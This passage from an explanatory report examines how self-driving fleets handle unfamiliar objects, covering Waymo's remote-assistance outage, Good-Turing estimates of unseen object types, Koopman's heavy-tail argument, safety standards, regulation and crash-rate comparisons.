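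The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. So the staff shortage that left cars waiting for advice also slowed efforts to move them.

Waymo's explanation of the cause is plausible, because a queue can grow very quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 70 agents take a minute over each request, and each of the 829 cars drives for five minutes before it needs help again. Without a queue, the cars would send

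829 / (5 + 1) ≈ 138 requests per minute

This is about twice as many requests as the agents can answer. At 70 answers per minute, each car gets an answer every 829/70 ≈ 12 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and waits for about seven. If the cars needed help only after every 25 minutes of driving, they would send about 32 requests per minute, and hardly any would wait. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were available that evening or how long a request took, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

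The stoppages were partly a result of design, since Waymo had chosen to make cars wait for confirmation, though Koopman told Fortune (2025) that they looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo said it had adopted the procedure early in its deployment, out of caution, and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. A check that makes a few cars safer can create a hazard when hundreds use it at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage highlighted the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

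Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an entire area as blacked out. Marking an area is sensible because the cars were all requesting help with much the same problem, and staff can now resolve it once for all of them. It would help less after an earthquake, when each car might face a different obstruction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, notes that a power cut could also disable wireless communications, that companies may handle queues badly, and that stationary robotaxis can block one another, so staff may have to release them in a particular order.

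A car therefore needs a fallback that works when nobody replies. Aurora (2026) told Markey that the safety of its trucks should not depend on a reply, and that a truck that got none would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Smith says a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 of SAE's scale, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, which does not. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping just anywhere would no longer qualify.

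A time limit on waiting would partly address this concern. At a dark traffic light, a car that gets no answer within, say, 20 seconds could cross cautiously as at a four-way stop, or pull over beyond the intersection. The same limit would be dangerous after a collision, because the car could start moving with someone trapped beneath it.

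## How can a developer show that unknown objects are rare enough?

Cautious stops and requests for remote help are tolerable only if cars seldom need them, so a developer has to estimate how often its cars will meet something new. A list of known objects can't provide that estimate. If engineers record a million encounters and sort them into 500 types, there may be exactly 500 types in the world, or there may be 5,000, most of them too rare to have turned up yet. Adding a class called "other" makes the list formally complete but doesn't change how often a car meets something nobody prepared it for. The developer can instead estimate the chance that the next encounter will involve a type missing from the recordings.

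### The Good-Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953. If n is the number of encounters and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once,

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. We can remove each encounter from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. If the record contains four ladders, three mattresses, two dogs and one kangaroo, only the kangaroo has no match among the other nine encounters. One encounter in ten would therefore have been a surprise, which gives an estimate of 10%.

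If 40 types appear exactly once in a million encounters, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter involves an unseen type is 40/1,000,000, or one in 25,000. At four million miles a week and one relevant encounter per mile, a fleet would meet an unseen type about 160 times a week. Most of these encounters would be harmless. If one in ten of these objects is in the car's path, and the car's default response fails for one in a hundred of those, the fleet would have about eight failures a year. Good-Turing estimates only the rate of new types, so the developer also needs to know how often the default response fails.

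The estimate also has a margin of error. In this example, a standard formula for a 95% upper limit gives about 0.5%, more than 100 times the estimate. The formula's margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of encounters, so the developer would need 100 times as many encounters to make the margin ten times smaller.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a limit that adapts to the data and is often tighter. It also stays valid if the developer checks it every day and stops testing when it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary limit. Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type has fallen below some level u. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, each familiar encounter multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each new type multiplies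 it by u, which nearly wipes it out. While the true chance is still u or higher, the bets do not gain on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For u = 0.004%, reaching 20 takes

ln 20 / 0.00004 ≈ 75,000

familiar encounters in a row. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and starting times, because nobody knows the best ones in advance.

### What the count leaves out

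These calculations assume that encounters are independent draws from the conditions in which the cars will operate. Encounters in fleet data are often not independent. If 50 cars pass the same sofa in one morning, sofas count as a common type, even though the cars passed only one. Fewer types then appear exactly once, so the estimate is too low. *Forking* (2026) measured an underestimate of this kind on text, where neighbouring words also depend on each other. Good-Turing estimates were between 86% and 94% of the true rate of new continuations after pairs of words or word fragments. The error could be much larger for a fleet whose cars share streets. Counting each physical object only once would reduce it.

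The answer also depends on what counts as a type. A developer who groups kangaroos, boars and loose horses as "animal" will have fewer types that appear only once than one who keeps them separate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can make the gap in coverage look smaller but never larger. They also replace "never seen" with "seen fewer than a chosen number of times", since one example is rarely enough to train a classifier. When they divided recordings from wearable motion sensors into very fine categories, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A sensible rule for driving is to separate two types whenever the car should respond to them differently.

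A developer also has to record each encounter correctly. If the software labels a kangaroo "pedestrian", an automatic count counts it as one. Li, Hays and colleagues allow for an unreliable automatic labeller by having people check a random share of its output, including cases it labels normal. In one experiment with recordings of AI coding agents, this cut the number of careful checks from 3,045 to 896, but the test needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. Random checks can't recover a chain that left no trace in the sensor data, because there is no entry to check.

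### Entering a new city

An estimate based on a record from Phoenix may not apply in other cities. If the company expands to a city where 1% of encounters involve local types of object that never occur in Phoenix, the chance of meeting an unseen type there is 250 times the 0.004% estimate, and the company could not detect this from the Phoenix data.

A developer who knows how conditions in service will differ from those in testing can partly correct for the difference. If freeways account for 10% of test encounters but will account for 40% in service, each new type found on a freeway should count four times. Li, Hays and colleagues prove that this weighting keeps their limit valid if the developer knows the ratio of the service share to the test share and the ratio has an upper bound. The ratio for motorcycles between Detroit and Miami is large but finite, so a developer could correct for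 it. If an object never appears in the first city, the developer has no observation to multiply and has to start a new count by driving in the new city, with a human at the wheel or under tight limits.

### The heavy tail

Even in one city, finding and fixing surprises may not make them much rarer. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds that differ only in how many types of surprise they contain. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

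| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between meetings with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types found | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Types found exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Unlimited | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve safety by 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Each kind of event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk.

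The row for types found exactly once follows from Koopman's assumptions and shows how a developer could tell the two worlds apart. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new type every 1.01 million miles, which matches the rate left after the fixes. Both worlds have the same total number of surprises, so a developer that publishes only the total doesn't show which world its cars are in.

Koopman's example shows that the method of driving, failing and fixing would not work if surprises had a heavy tail, but it doesn't show that surprises on real roads have one. His slide has a question mark after the phrase "heavy tail distribution". Real roads may well be a mixture of the two worlds. If half the surprises came from each, the same test would roughly double the distance between surprises, to about 2 million miles, and then progress would nearly stop.

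The example also assumes that each repair fixes one type. A general response, such as braking for anything solid in the lane, can cover thousands of types that nobody has listed. If it handled 90% of them, the distance between unsafe surprises in the second world would rise from 1 million to 10 million miles. Koopman's summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says that generalising from observed data to broader classes of unusual situations will help, but concludes that vehicles must also detect when they are facing a surprise.

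Koopman has since become more pessimistic about retraining. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that ordinary things in unusual combinations make the supply of rare cases practically infinite. For example, a car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a worker holding one. He adds that training on a known problem may not fix it, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. In his view, companies have already conceded the point by relying on remote assistants.

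### Fleet data and simulation

Developers reply that they can look for surprises before they happen on the road. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, has built a simulation tool called BreakPoint that searches for rare situations likely to end in a collision. The company uses the results to estimate overall risk, which it compares with human performance.

Such a search can be far more efficient than driving. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need almost five years to reach the billion miles in Koopman's example, while a simulator can concentrate on dangerous moments. A simulator can also combine familiar elements in ways that no car has yet recorded, which answers part of Koopman's point about combinations. But he objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". For example, a search that tries a virtual ladder in a thousand positions still can't test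 a trampoline unless someone has added one to the simulator.

Estimating a failure rate from simulated failures is also hard. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. They also found that one heavy-tailed curve describes the variation in both human and automated driving. This lends some support to Koopman's assumption, though the finding concerns vehicle behaviour rather than objects in the road.

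Waymo relies on experience from its fleet. It argues that good results after deployment build confidence in its process for approving software, and therefore confidence that results will be similar when it expands. Its injury crash rates give this some support, since they ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million driverless miles across the five areas where it reports results. All five areas are in the United States and none gets much snow, so the rates are weaker evidence about a city like Oslo.

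### What the standards ask

Three industry standards apply directly to this problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a working camera sends images to a classifier that has no class for kangaroos. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer then tries to find the unknown hazardous scenarios so that fewer remain, which is how Kodiak describes the purpose of BreakPoint.

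UL 4600 centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The argument must address whether the system's object ontology, or set of categories, adequately covers the operational design domain, and how the developer will monitor surprises once cars are in service. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety work to machine learning, including training and test data.

None of the three sets a maximum rate for unknown objects, so each developer has to choose a target and defend it. A Good-Turing estimate could be part of that argument, and so could a record of how the rate of surprises changes over time.

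Critics think the standards still focus too much on hazards that have already been identified. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the usual terminology emphasises specifically identified hazards and assumes a human supervisor, neither of which suits a driverless car in an open world. Madala and Do object in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 21448 and UL 4600 refer only indirectly to analysing unknowns, and do so from the viewpoint of engineers, who may recognise things that the car's software cannot.

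### What the law requires

The United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the broadest new rules on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must present a safety case, run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and show that they are at least as safe as a competent human driver. The drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits unknown objects, because the obstacles in a fixed test would soon become known. But it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

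The UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries have objected. China and the United States supported the new rules, but neither belongs to the agreement that would make this regulation binding. They belong to a parallel agreement under which countries write global rules into their own law, and China sets its own mandatory national standards.

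The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is a binding EU regulation for fully automated vehicles. For most uses, a manufacturer taking the EU's small-series route can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. This cap limits how many cars can have the same undiscovered gap in perception, though it does not address unknown objects specifically.

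An amendment lifted the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires these cars to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. It defines objects by whether they can move and whether they are moving, so the duty does not depend on a list of classes. The main collision tests are narrower because they use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system could pass those tests with a child-sized dummy and still fail to detect a chain, unless the approval authority asked for more.

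US federal regulators act mostly after something has gone wrong. Recalls follow the discovery of a defect, and a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. Neither requires a developer to estimate before deployment how often its cars will encounter unknown objects.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended a check at that earlier stage. It asked NHTSA to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the NTSB (2021) listed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. It also called NHTSA's belief that companies analysed risks rigorously before road tests "probably unrealistic". The NTSB had also urged states to have experts review a developer's plan for managing risk before granting a test permit.

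After the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation for driver-assistance guidelines that address known system limitations and set maximum speeds according to what a system can do. It also asked NHTSA to require cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record more data about these systems. Better records would help manufacturers discover gaps they had not anticipated, but only after a crash.

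### Does the overall record settle the matter?

Arguably, none of this detail matters if driverless cars crash much less than people do. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which compared 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

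An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. The researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

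These figures are strong evidence that unknown objects have not caused enough injuries to cancel out Waymo's other advantages. The company's breakdown of injury crashes narrows the question further. These are some of its categories, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
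| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| All others | 20 | 3 |

A car that hit a sofa would probably appear under "single vehicle" or "all others", which together contain only five crashes. A car that braked for a harmless bag and was struck from behind would appear under "front to rear", where Waymo's advantage is smallest. The table does not show how many of the 88 crashes began that way.

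A rare type of crash can become much more common without noticeably changing the overall crash rate. Suppose that mishandled unknown objects cause one injury crash every 100 million miles, or 0.01 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that rate rose tenfold, the total would increase to 0.76, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%.

A fleet with a clean record may also be riskier than it seems. If it has had no crashes of some kind in n miles, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. For 271.3 million miles, that is about one crash per 90 million miles, a distance that a fleet driving four million miles a week covers in less than six months. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the record. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes that led to the company's November recall.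 Injury counts also omit near misses and harmless collisions, such as the 16 with chains and gates, although these are often the first sign of a gap.

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough through its safety case, before it releases software, and treats the crash comparison as a later check rather than proof. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman likewise calls a net reduction in harm only a starting point. He and Widen have proposed further criteria, including that a company must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or let its software drive negligently. A fleet that repeatedly failed to recognise wheelchair users could shift risk onto them even if it injured fewer people overall.

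Even the average is unavailable for other companies, because federal rules do not require developers to report how far their cars drive. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The rules on which minor crashes count also changed in 2025, which complicates comparisons over time. To assess rare categories, a regulator would need the mileage, the number of unfamiliar objects each fleet had met, and the number of types among those objects that had appeared only once.
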